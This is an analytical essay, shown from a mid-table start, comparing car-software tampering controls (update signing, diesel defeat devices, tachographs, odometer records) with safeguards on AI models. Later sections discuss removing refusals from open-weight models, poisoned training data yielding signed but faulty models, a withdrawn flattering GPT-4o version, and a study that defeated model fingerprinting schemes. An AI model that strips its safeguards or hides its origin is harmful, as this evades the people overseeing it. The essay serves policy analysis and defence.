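| The director's keys | Choose genuine images that don't work together | Install new software on an ECU that makes the full check |
| The director's keys and the car's main ECU | Install any software on an ECU that makes only the partial check | Install new software on an ECU that makes the full check |
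| A supplier's keys and those of the director, timestamp and snapshot roles | Install any software on the ECUs whose images that supplier signs | Install new software on other suppliers' ECUs that make the full check |

Uptane doesn't protect against an attacker who inserts malicious code before the supplier signs the image. The signatures would be genuine, so every check would succeed.

Uptane also offers little protection against a car's owner. The standard does not cover manual tampering with ECUs outside the vehicle or problems with programming through the diagnostic port, and it acknowledges that a user can replace an ECU with one from another company. In 2016 Fiat Chrysler said that someone had put older software back on the Jeep that researchers used for their second attack. Uptane's version check should catch old software that arrives as an update, but the standard does not guarantee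 this for software loaded by cable.

### The manufacturer's own access

Uptane makes it harder for an outsider to take over a carmaker's update system. The carmaker can still use the system to change every car it has sold, and buyers have begun to see this as a risk in itself.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside networks. One was a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old vehicle from the Dutch company VDL. Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed Yutong could turn its buses off remotely.

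Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports more cautiously that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus. Yutong had direct access to each bus for software updates and fault diagnosis, and this access included the control system for the battery and power supply, through a Romanian SIM card. The VDL bus did not carry this risk because it couldn't receive updates over the air. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet.

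Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the bus's communication unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that updates affected only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and that the company installed them only with the operator's approval.

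Ruter and Yutong disagree about whether Yutong's access reaches the power supply. Ruter's account deserves more weight on that point because Ruter had examined a bus and Yutong had a commercial interest in denying the problem. But Ruter described only what Yutong could do, and did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access.

The risk doesn't depend on the manufacturer's nationality. Sustainable Bus points out that other modern buses, including a Mercedes model, also receive updates over the air. A Danish review found no documented cybersecurity weakness specific to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

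Signatures don't protect a buyer from the manufacturer, so Ruter began setting up a way to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. The bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, which made those systems easy to isolate. Ruter also planned stricter security requirements for future purchases.

A private owner could use a similar barrier to block the update that would undo a modification to the car. Uptane can't deliver an update over a connection the owner has cut. The carmaker may notice that the car has stopped reporting, but cars also go offline for ordinary reasons, such as a long stay in an underground garage.

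### When updates stop

Many cars stay on the road for longer than anyone has promised to maintain their software. The average car in the US is 12.8 years old, and the EU requires five years of updates for phones but sets no minimum for cars, according to *Nobody knows how long a software-defined car lasts* (Popa, 2026). The American electric carmaker Rivian tries to include enough spare computing capacity for seven to ten years of upgrades, but it makes an open-ended commitment only for safety and security updates.

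A car can also lose functions because of another company's decision. Popa describes how millions of vehicles lost their emergency call service when AT&T switched off its 3G network in 2022.

Under Regulation 156, existing approvals remain valid after a manufacturer's SUMS certificate expires. This protects owners from losing their cars' approval because of the manufacturer's lapse, but it also lets a car keep its approval when nobody is maintaining its software. In May 2026, Germany asked about the legal basis for a manufacturer's duties after production ends. That question is even harder to answer when the manufacturer has gone out of business, because there is nobody to fine or instruct.

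If a manufacturer becomes insolvent and nobody renews the signed statements in a system like Uptane, they eventually expire. The cars continue to run the software they have, but they reject new updates. An independent company that found and fixed a dangerous flaw could not distribute the repair through this system without the signing keys. If an administrator sold the keys to raise money for creditors, the buyer would gain the manufacturer's access to every car.

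An open-weight AI model doesn't have this problem. Anyone who has the weights can keep running the model after its developer shuts down, and can fine-tune it to fix faults.

### Signing an AI model

A developer can sign an AI model much as a carmaker signs software. The weights of a large model usually fill several files, and other files describe its structure and how it divides text into pieces. The developer calculates a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. A user's computer recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has changed even one weight, the hash of the file containing it won't match the one in the list.

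The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for model signing in 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its catalogue.

Signing helps people who want the genuine model. Suppose a hospital downloads a model from a website where an intruder has replaced the weights with a version that gives dangerous advice about one drug. Ordinary testing might miss this, but a signature check would detect the replacement. A company can also set up its servers to load only models that its safety team has signed, which would stop an employee from installing an untested version by mistake.

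A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone slipped harmful examples into the training data, the developer would sign the resulting model along with its hidden fault, just as a carmaker would sign an update that contained malicious code from a supplier.

### Who does the checking

Whether a signature can prevent tampering depends on who checks it and what happens when the check fails. A hospital that checks a model's signature wants the check to work, so it won't use the model if the signature is wrong. Someone who has deliberately trained away a model's refusals already knows the files no longer match the signature and can skip the check.

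Unlike an ordinary computer, which runs whatever model its owner gives it, an ECU with secure boot checks the signature itself and won't start altered software, even if the owner wants it to. The signature restrains the owner only because the ECU enforces it. Phones and game consoles have similar checks. Owners have sometimes defeated them, but they can't run altered software without doing so.

Developers could build the refusal into the programs that run models, but several of the most popular are open source, so a user could remove the check or keep an older copy without it. The check would have to be in hardware that the user can't easily change, and that hardware would have to refuse every other program that can run a model.

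Websites and cloud companies could do some of the checking instead. A website that distributes models could require uploaders to sign them with a verified identity, which would make it easier to identify who published a dangerous version. It could also block the hashes of versions known to be harmful, but this is a weak measure because changing one weight slightly gives the file a completely different hash without noticeably affecting the model's answers.

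A list of permitted hashes would be much harder to get around. A cloud company that ran only the models on the list would keep out unknown modified versions, but it would also keep out every legitimate fine-tuned model until someone had examined and approved it. The list would have no effect on people who run models on their own hardware.

If a developer discovers that a model it has released gives useful help with weapons, it can publish a corrected version and withdraw its signature from the old one. Careful users will switch, but anyone who wants the weapons help will keep the old files. Uptane protects against old software because the ECU stores a record of the last version it accepted. A computer running downloaded weights has no such record unless its owner sets one up, and the owner could also erase it.

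The provider of a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. The provider could also make the model worse or switch it off, so its customers are in the same position as Ruter was before it added its own check. A hospital that runs open weights on its own computers avoids that risk but has to find and install safety corrections itself.

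## Diesel emission controls: owners who remove them

Burning diesel produces soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. Diesel vehicles have equipment that removes most of both, but it costs money to maintain, and an owner can often get more power or better fuel economy without it. The owner benefits from disabling the equipment, but the public breathes the added pollution.

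A modern diesel truck has several emission controls. One sends part of the exhaust back through the engine, so that less NOx forms. A filter traps soot, and in many trucks a catalyst breaks down the remaining NOx using diesel exhaust fluid, which the driver has to refill. The engine's ECU controls these devices. A diagnostic system monitors them and turns on a warning light when one fails. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), puts the NOx emissions of a modern diesel pickup at 0.2 grams per mile, about a fiftieth of what was normal in the 1980s.

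According to the report, some owners remove the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, and others want more power, lower fuel consumption or a customised truck. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* that many of the mechanics convicted for this work argue that they were helping people who couldn't afford repairs. That is probably true of some customers, but EPA estimated that about half of the tampering it found involved trucks no more than three years old, and few trucks of that age need a new exhaust system. The ages are approximate because the agency inferred them from the average model year of the trucks that each product fitted.

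### Counting the tampered trucks

The EPA's 2020 report appears to be the first attempt in any country to measure the scale of emissions tampering, according to DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020). The EPA had no representative sample of trucks to inspect, so it counted sales.

Removing the hardware almost always requires altered engine software. The companies that sell this software usually lock each copy to one vehicle so that customers can't share it, so the agency counted each sale as one tampered truck. It used sales records from 26 companies, obtained during about five years of civil investigations, and included only pickups with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds. When it had only a distributor's records for a product, it assumed that the distributor made 25%, 50% or 75% of the sales, depending on how many others offered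 the product, and scaled the number up.

On this basis, owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 pickups between 2010 and 2019, or about 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of extra NOx and 5,000 tons of extra particulate matter, which includes soot. The extra NOx was equivalent to adding another 9 million untampered diesel pickups to the road.

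That comparison implies that a tampered truck emits roughly 16 times as much NOx over its life as an untampered one. In the agency's tests, trucks with all their controls removed emitted 30 to 300 times as much. The lifetime figure is lower partly because a truck's emissions are normal until someone tampers with it. The agency also used a more cautious method, based on the makers' certification figures, for models it had not tested.

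The report says it does not estimate how common tampering is nationally. It leaves out 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data, as well as trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware, although tests showed that changing the software alone can triple NOx emissions. Some errors could make the count too high, since a buyer might never have installed the software, and the percentages for distributors were rough guesses. The omissions probably outweigh these errors, so the real number of tampered pickups was likely higher.

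### How Volkswagen's case differs

Volkswagen's diesel scandal also involved what regulators call a defeat device, but the manufacturer rather than the owners had installed it, at the factory. The device was software for cheating the official test. *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about half a million, close to the number of tampered pickups in the 2020 report.

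In the Volkswagen case, the authorities could go after a single company that knew what it had built and had the money to pay. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. That comes to about $8,600 for each affected car in the United States. The tampered pickups, by contrast, involved dozens of firms that had written the software, many more that had sold or installed it, and hundreds of thousands of owners.

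The two kinds of cheating also need different defences. A lock on the ECU works only against outsiders such as tuning firms. A better test before sale might catch a manufacturer, but not a change an owner makes years later. Measuring the exhaust of vehicles in ordinary traffic could catch either kind.

### Action against sellers

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emission controls. It also prohibits making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to defeat them, if the person knows or should know that this is its purpose. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each such part. For tampering, it was $4,819 for each act by an individual and $48,192 for each act by a manufacturer or dealer.

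EPA concentrated on companies that made or sold defeat devices, and on commercial fleets and repair shops that routinely removed controls. It had identified 32 makers of the software used in removing controls, so each successful case could affect thousands of trucks. It hoped the states would reduce demand, since many prohibit driving or selling a tampered vehicle.

EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. According to its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency concluded 172 civil cases in that period, with penalties of $55.5 million, or about $323,000 per case. It completed 17 criminal cases, which led to $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison. *The EPA Is Not on Track to Reach Its National Compliance Initiative* (2023), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that the enforcement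 office would miss 10 of the initiative's 40 targets.

The penalties were often small compared with the size of the business. Guillén reports that prosecutors connected Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 defeat devices between 2014 and 2019. He and his company owed $10 million in criminal fines and civil penalties, or less than $40 per device. In Idaho, one of Barry Pierce's companies had revenue of $14 million in 2018 and part of 2019. A court sentenced him to four months in prison and ordered him and his retail businesses to pay $1 million. Another seller kept selling after the agency warned him in 2015, and sold more than 14,000 devices in total.

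A company could treat fines like these as a cost of doing business. Prison is harder to treat that way, so the later change in criminal policy matters more than it would seem from the sums of money involved.

The EPA left defeat devices off its list of enforcement priorities for 2024 to 2027 and returned them to routine enforcement. SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List* presents this as recognition of the parts industry's commitment to complying with the law. SEMA is the industry's trade association, so it has an interest in that explanation.

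### The retreat from prosecution

In November 2025, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had spent seven months in prison for disabling emission controls on trucks. Two months later, the Justice Department ordered federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop the cases they had. According to CBS News, the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations.

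The department relied on an argument from the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, a body shop owner convicted of tampering. Her lawyers argued that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain a vehicle's diagnostic software, so altering it can be a civil violation but not a crime. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, arguing in an internal memo that Congress had wanted vehicles to meet the emission standards in everyday use as well as at the time of sale. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the government dismissed the case while the appeal was pending, so the appeal court did not settle the question.

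In March 2026, a court ended the probation of Rudolf's company and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company. The government did not oppose the request. In July, Trump pardoned Rudolf, Pierce and seven others. In December, he pardoned nine more people and a Louisiana company whose owner said it had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles, according to *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons* (Lockridge, 2026).

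The civil rules changed much less. E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* notes that the administration may still seek civil penalties from sellers. In June 2026, the White House's *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix* directed the EPA to "consider deprioritizing" civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. That protection for repairs does not cover someone who permanently removes a filter, because that is not a restoration. On 1 July, EPA (2026) wrote to manufacturers that a person may disable a control temporarily during a repair if the vehicle is back in its certified configuration before it returns to service.

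Arnold & Porter conclude that the memorandum and the letter add little to the agency's existing policy. Since 1974 the agency has accepted repairs that a person has a reasonable basis to think won't increase emissions, and its 2020 policy already prioritized enforcement against companies over enforcement against individual owners. State laws against tampering still apply.

Removing the controls is still illegal, but sellers no longer risk prison under federal law, and the pardons may lead them to expect that they would be pardoned if convicted. Nobody has yet published figures showing whether tampering has increased as a result.

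### Europe's duties on manufacturers

The US rules rely largely on investigators to find the sellers. The EU's Euro 7 regulation also requires manufacturers to design their vehicles to minimise weaknesses that would allow tampering, and to fix such weaknesses when they are discovered.

Euro 7 also requires vehicles to monitor their own exhaust emissions on the road. A tamperer could alter the monitor, so the regulation's definition of tampering covers the monitor too.

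As adopted in 2024, the regulation applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to new types of lorries and buses from 28 May 2028, so it is too early to know whether its duties reduce tampering. The millions of older diesels already in use will keep the protections they were built with, and their emission controls are the most likely to need expensive repairs.

The duty to remedy weaknesses is the most useful addition. Once a tuning firm advertises a new method, the carmaker can buy the product, find the weakness it exploits and fix it in new cars. Fixing it in cars already sold is harder because their owners may refuse the update.

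### Locks, power cuts and exhaust measurements

Nobody has cleanly compared the ways to prevent tampering. The 2020 estimate covers only the period before the US enforcement initiative began, so it can't show what the initiative achieved. The numbers of cases and fines measure the agency's effort, and a high number could reflect either effective enforcement or widespread tampering. The available evidence still shows some strengths and weaknesses of each approach.

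Removing emission controls nearly always requires changing the engine's software, so a lock on that software could help prevent removal. The locks on the pickups in the 2020 report failed so badly that at least 57 competing product lines reached the market. Those trucks are now old, and newer locks may work better.

Trucks also have a protection that makes tampering or neglect inconvenient. If the exhaust fluid tank runs dry, the engine reduces its power until the driver refills the tank. In July 2026, the EPA proposed to end these power cuts. Wolfe (2026) called the cuts "troublesome" in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, an article in a magazine for truck fleets.

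Eight environmental groups argued in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the power cuts are the main way of making sure drivers use the fluid, and that ending them would encourage tampering. They calculated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra NOx between 2027 and 2055 would total 2.4 to 4.3 million tons and cause 16,200 to 37,300 premature deaths. At 20%, the extra NOx would be about ten times as much. These figures are scenarios rather than predictions, since the groups did not estimate how many drivers would stop using the fluid.

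The power cut discourages drivers from saving money by leaving the exhaust-fluid tank empty. But if a faulty sensor triggers it when the tank is full, the driver may lose a day's work, and removing the system begins to look like a repair. If a protection often harms honest owners, some of them will buy ways around it.

Inspection avoids this problem if it measures the exhaust directly. According to EPA, software sold for use with removed controls typically also keeps the warning light off and suppresses the fault codes, so an inspector who relies on the diagnostic system may pass a truck with no filter. A fully tampered pickup emits at least 30 times the normal amount of NOx, so even a fairly crude instrument should detect it. The police can then use the number plate to find the owner.

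Measuring exhaust requires staff and equipment on many roads and catches one vehicle at a time. Action against a seller prevents many modifications at once but leaves existing ones in place. The two work best together, because customers will pay less if they risk being caught on the road, and the modification is harder to find when fewer people sell it. The US had begun to combine them. According to the EPA, 26 states sent staff to the training it offered for inspectors between 2020 and 2023.

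### AI models with their safeguards removed

The trade in modified trucks closely resembles the sharing of AI models without safeguards, thousands of which people can download from sites such as Hugging Face. In both cases, the user benefits, and any harm falls mostly on other people.

Users of modified models are harder to count than modified trucks. The EPA could treat one sale as one truck because the sellers had locked each copy of their software to a vehicle. Model files have no such lock. A site can count its downloads, but one person may download the same model ten times, and a single download may serve a thousand people if someone runs it as an online service. The count also misses copies that people share elsewhere. The number of modified versions on a site therefore indicates how easy they are to find, but it is a poor measure of how many people use them.

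The harm is also spread more evenly across tampered trucks than across users of tampered models. Every truck without controls adds pollution on every mile it drives, so halving the number of tampered trucks roughly halves the extra pollution. Most people who use a model without refusals may never do anything dangerous with it, because they are writing violent fiction or just dislike being refused. The gravest risk comes from the very few who want help with something like a biological weapon, and each of them needs only one working copy. Enforcement that removed 90% of the supply would be a great success for air quality but would give much less protection against dangerous uses of AI, unless the people with the worst intentions were also among those who gave up looking.

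A person with little technical skill who can't find a modified model on a well-known site may not know where else to search. For other harms, such as harassment or fake sexual images, the number of users matters more, so making modified models harder to find should reduce the harm more nearly in proportion to the drop in users.

Sellers of defeat devices were vulnerable to enforcement because they ran businesses. They advertised, had revenue to lose, and kept invoices and customer records that the EPA could demand. Someone who uploads a modified AI model for free has no invoices or revenue. They may also use a false name, and a fine has little effect on someone the authorities can't identify.

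The website itself is easier to find. In 2023 the US government sued the online marketplace eBay, partly over defeat devices sold by its users. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that eBay fell under a law that shields websites from liability for their users' content. Governments that want model-hosting sites to police their uploads may therefore need to explicitly require it.

Such a duty would need a workable definition of what to remove. The Clean Air Act's test, whether a part's principal effect is to defeat a control, would translate fairly well. It would cover a model whose uploader advertises it as free of refusals, but probably not one that lost some of its refusals by accident when someone fine-tuned it on medical records. The second model could be just as dangerous, so a test based on purpose would have to be combined with a test of what the model does. Emission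 controls are also compulsory on cars, while safeguards on AI models mostly are not, and it would be odd to prohibit people from removing a safeguard that the developer was free to leave out.

Even if a site promptly removed every such model, copies would remain on people's computers. Users could upload them again under other names or move them to sites in other countries. Shutting down a tuning firm likewise leaves its software in the trucks it has already modified. But each new truck needs its own copy of the software, and each new engine design needs new work by skilled people, so the supply of software for new trucks shrinks if the skilled firms have closed.

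Removing modified versions of newly released AI models from hosting sites could help in the same way if making each one took skill and time. It often takes little of either now, so someone can post a replacement soon after a site deletes a modified model. Takedowns would be more useful if developers could build safeguards that were hard to remove.

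## Odometers and tachographs: protected devices and independent records

An inspector can detect a truck's missing exhaust filter by measuring its emissions, but a false odometer reading looks the same as a true one. Guarding against false readings requires either a device that is hard to falsify or a separate record to compare them with, and Europe has tried both. Trucks carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records the driver's hours and that the EU has redesigned several times to resist fraud. For car mileage, Belgium left the odometer mostly unchanged and built a history of readings stored outside the car.

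### A protected recorder for drivers' hours

EU law normally limits truck and bus drivers to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The rules mainly cover goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. Drivers and their employers can earn more by breaking the limits, but tired drivers endanger everyone on the road. The tachograph records when the vehicle moves and who is driving it.

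A sensor on the gearbox sends movement signals to a recording unit in the cab. The sensor and unit encrypt their messages, so the unit can reject signals from a substitute sensor. Each driver inserts a personal smart card, which keeps a copy of their record. Workshops and police officers have their own cards, and only a workshop card allows someone to recalibrate the tachograph. Seals show whether anyone has opened the equipment, and an approved workshop must inspect it at least every two years.

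A manufacturer can't sell a tachograph without a security certificate, which requires an independent laboratory to test the device against attackers with a defined level of skill. UN Regulation 155 is much less specific and lets the carmaker decide how strongly to protect mileage data.

Even so, the EU has had to keep changing the design. It introduced the digital tachograph in 2006 to replace devices that drew a trace on a paper disc, and updated the rules in 2009, partly to prevent fraud, according to *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph*. One weakness was that the recording unit depended on a single sensor, so someone who interfered with it could make a moving truck appear to be parked. Newer devices therefore check the sensor against a second source of movement data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018)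 explains that the "smart" tachograph, which the EU approved in 2014, added a satellite receiver and a short-range radio link for roadside checks.

These changes take years to reach trucks. When the Commission proposed the radio link in 2011, Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters* predicted that the new device was at least six years away. New trucks had to have it from June 2019, but older trucks could keep their existing devices for several more years.

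No redesign can stop a driver from inserting a colleague's card. The card is genuine and the encryption works, but the hours go on the wrong person's record. To catch this, an officer has to stop the truck and compare the card with the person at the wheel.

### Choosing which trucks to stop

The tachograph's radio link helps officers choose which trucks to stop, since most trucks on a busy road are not worth stopping. Officers use a reader, beside the road or in a patrol car, to collect a small set of data from a passing truck. The tachograph sends the data only to authorised equipment. The data include faults in the sensor, attempts to breach the device's security, driving without a valid card, and conflicts between the two sources of movement data.

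The second version of the smart tachograph transmits 25 data items instead of 19, including whether the driver has exceeded the permitted hours, according to the trade publication trans.info. Every member state was supposed to be able to read the data remotely from 19 August 2024, but some still lacked the equipment. The European Labour Authority (2025) describes a system developed in Italy that analyses all 25 items to make roadside checks more cost-effective.

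Suppose 20 of every 1,000 trucks have a manipulated tachograph, and the reader flags 16 of them along with 49 of the other 980. Officers who stop all 65 flagged trucks will find manipulation in about one in four. They will miss the other four manipulated trucks, which transmitted nothing suspicious. If they instead stopped 65 trucks at random, they would find one or two manipulated tachographs on average.

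Under the tachograph rules, the remote reading is a "pre-filter" that doesn't replace a formal inspection, according to the text published by the Government of Gibraltar. EU law also prohibits automatic fines based on the reading. An officer has to stop the truck and examine it, which protects honest drivers whose sensors have broken.

Enforcement figures are harder to interpret when officers target which trucks to check. If they find manipulation in a quarter of the trucks they select, the share among all trucks is probably far lower. Occasional random checks would give a better estimate, but officers would have to stop many honest drivers.

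### Belgium's Car-Pass

It would be expensive to put a device as well protected as a tachograph in every car, and used-car buyers mainly need to know whether the mileage is true. Belgium's solution is to have many businesses write the mileage down. It works as follows, according to Car-Pass' *Annual Report*, published by the non-profit association that runs the system:

1. Whenever a garage, tyre company, body shop or inspection station works on a car or light van, it must send the odometer reading to Car-Pass. Since 2024, businesses have also had to describe the work they did. Manufacturers must send readings from their connected cars.
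2. Car-Pass stores the readings for each vehicle in a central database, which contains no personal data about the owner.
3. Before selling the vehicle, the owner obtains a document, also called a Car-Pass, that is no more than two months old. Private sellers need one as well as dealers.
4. The buyer sees the past readings with their dates, the maintenance history and any safety recalls that still need attention.
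5. If the seller doesn't provide the document, the buyer can ask to cancel the sale and get a full refund.

The refund gives the buyer a reason to ask for the document and the seller a reason to get it, so the state doesn't have to check every sale. The association pays its costs by selling the documents, without subsidies.

In 2025 Car-Pass received almost 23 million odometer readings from manufacturers and from 14,597 businesses and establishments. Inspection stations supplied 28% and connected cars 22%, while most of the rest came from garages and other businesses in the trade. The average active vehicle had 20 readings in its history. A seller can change the odometer in an afternoon, but that doesn't alter the readings others have already sent in.

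### Two earlier readings

Suppose a tyre shop records 118,000 km on a car in March 2023, and a garage records 143,000 km in May 2024. In October 2025, the owner winds the odometer back to 85,000 km and offers the car for sale.

The buyer can see at once that something is wrong, because true mileage never falls. Two businesses recorded earlier readings that fit together, so it is harder for the seller to blame a typing error at the tyre shop than if there were only one. The car covered 25,000 km in the 14 months between those readings, which is a normal distance. If the owner kept driving at that rate for the next 17 months, the true figure would be about 173,000 km, roughly twice what the odometer shows.

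A more careful seller might wind the odometer back only to 145,000 km. That is higher than the last recorded reading, so the history wouldn't prove fraud, although a buyer might wonder why the car had hardly moved for 17 months. If a car travels *r* kilometres a month and its last reading is *t* months old, a seller can hide at most *rt* kilometres without the new reading falling below the last one. The average Belgian car was driven 14,172 km in 2025. At that rate, a seller could hide up to about 3,500 km if readings were taken every three months, and about 28,000 km if they were taken every two years.

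The comparison doesn't catch an odometer that has always counted too slowly, because each reading would still be higher than the one before. It works best against a large change just before a sale, when, according to Car-Pass, most fraud happens.

### How much fraud remains

Before the first Car-Pass appeared in December 2006, at least 10% of used cars sold in Belgium had a falsified odometer, according to an estimate cited by Car-Pass (2025). The association puts this at more than 60,000 cases a year. In 2025 it found 1,466 cases, of which 923 involved sales within Belgium, or 0.12% of all such sales.

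These figures are not strictly comparable, because the old one is an estimate of all fraud and the new one counts only the cases that the database exposed. But only a great deal of undetected fraud could explain the difference. If 10% of the roughly 747,000 domestic sales in 2025 had involved fraud, the database would have missed almost 99% of it, despite an average of 20 readings per car. Belgium has no obvious comparison group, so some of the decline could have other causes, but Car-Pass is the most likely explanation for most of it.

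The number of odometer fraud cases has changed little in recent years. Car-Pass found 1,557 in 2017 and 1,650 in 2018, according to The Brussels Times' *More fraud with secondhand cars in Belgium*. The largest fraud of 2025 involved a 2010 Mercedes whose odometer had dropped from 562,690 km to 192,030 km.

In a survey of 552 recent buyers, 65% said they had consulted the Car-Pass before buying. The others still benefit, because sellers usually can't tell in advance who will check. But many online advertisements lack the legally required link to the vehicle's history, so some buyers see the history only after they have chosen a car.

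### Cars that cross a border

Belgian odometer records are of little use for checking a car that has been driven only in another country. In 2025 Car-Pass issued 108,183 documents for imported vehicles and found fraud in 543 cases, or 0.50%, about four times the domestic rate. It had foreign readings for only a little more than half of the imports. If nearly all the detected cases were in that group, the group's fraud rate was closer to 1%. The rate may be even higher among imports without foreign readings, since a dishonest dealer would prefer a car with no history.

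Exchanging data with other countries has helped reduce odometer fraud in Belgium. Belgium receives readings from the Dutch vehicle authority, and fraud on cars from the Netherlands fell by 90% in a few years, according to Car-Pass' *Exchange of odometer readings between EU member states urgently needed*. Since 2020, manufacturers and importers have also had to supply the readings they hold when a car enters Belgium. Car-Pass reports that the detected fraud rate for all imports fell from 2.4% in 2020 to 0.58% in 2023.

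The association says that fraud costs EU consumers billions of euros a year, in a market of more than 60 million used cars. It campaigns for other countries to adopt its system, so it has an interest in reporting a large figure. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed national databases modelled on Car-Pass and, according to the European Parliament, a common platform to connect national vehicle registers and inspection databases.

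Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 2 December 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Roadworthiness package* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to adopt it formally, and member states will then have three years to write it into national law.

Reports of the deal differ on how many businesses must contribute odometer readings. According to WinFuture's *Mit dem Auto ins Ausland* (2026), the databases will collect readings from every periodic inspection, from manufacturers' authorised workshops and from connected cars. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026) describes a duty to record readings at inspections and to identify other ways to collect them, such as letting repairers contribute.

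The difference matters because inspections are infrequent. EU law requires them only once every two years for cars more than four years old, and a younger car may never have had one. More than a third of the used cars Belgium imported in 2025 were less than two years old. A database that relied on inspections would often have no readings for those cars, and the manufacturer's readings would be the only useful ones.

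### Testing where an AI model came from

Car-Pass depends on a stable identity for each car, regular visits to people who report its mileage honestly, and a buyer who checks the record. AI models have no serial number, but researchers have found ways to test whether one model derives from another, even after fine-tuning. A signature on a model file can't show this, because any change to the file invalidates the signature.

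*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses only models' outputs to test whether one model was derived from another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did, so a fine-tuned model continues many texts the same way its parent does. The tester sends many varied prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and a group of unrelated control models, then checks whether the suspect's outputs match the parent's significantly more often than they match those of any control.

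If the suspect model chooses the same next word as the parent on 62% of prompts, but agrees with the controls on only 35% to 41%, that is strong evidence that the suspect and parent are related. If it agrees with the parent on 40%, the test is inconclusive. The controls are necessary because all language models learn similar patterns of language, and no fixed percentage separates related models from unrelated ones.

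On benchmarks with more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the models that the tester labelled as derived were derived, and it found 80 to 90% of all the derived models. This is accurate enough to decide what to investigate, like the remote reading of a tachograph, but it would be weak evidence for a penalty, since up to one in ten of the models labelled as derived was not. The models were also small by current standards, and two models fine-tuned from the same third model would resemble each other even though neither came from the other.

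An examiner who has the weights can better tell whether two models share an origin, because traces of the random starting weights remain after training. Models trained separately therefore differ in ways that models with a common origin do not. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. They also designed a test that still worked after someone had deliberately disguised the weights or retrained individual layers from scratch.

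Developers can also plant a fingerprint on purpose, for example by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Such a fingerprint often survives ordinary fine-tuning, but it is less reliable against someone who wants to hide the model's origin. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) considered a dishonest company that runs somebody else's model as a service. They defeated all ten fingerprinting schemes they attacked, while the models remained useful to customers.

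A registry could store these fingerprints along with each model's known relatives. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the model they started from, but this is like asking the seller of a car to state its mileage. The site could run a provenance test on each upload and publish the result beside the uploader's statement. This would provide an independent record, as a garage does for mileage, but only for models uploaded to the site.

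### A model on a private computer

A model that someone runs privately partly meets the condition of a stable identity. If investigators obtained the file, they could probably establish which published model it came from. But that would not identify the individual copy, because thousands of people may hold identical files and nothing in the weights distinguishes one person's copy from another's.

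A car needs tyres, repairs and inspections, so its owner regularly takes it to people who honestly record the mileage. AI models get no such regular check, because they don't wear out and their owners never have to show them to anyone. A cloud company could examine the models on the computers it rents out, but its customers expect it to keep their data confidential.

There is also no buyer to check for tampering when someone removes a model's refusals for personal use. A falsified odometer deceives the car's next owner, who wants to know the true mileage and can refuse to pay. The person who modifies a model for their own use deceives nobody, and the people who might be harmed are not party to any sale.

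A reliable history of a model would also be harder to interpret than a list of odometer readings. Mileage can only rise, so a reading lower than an earlier one proves tampering. A model that refuses fewer requests than its parent may have lost its safeguards, or a hospital may have fine-tuned it to discuss drug doses that the parent refused to discuss. Provenance tests can show that the two models are related, but not which of these happened.

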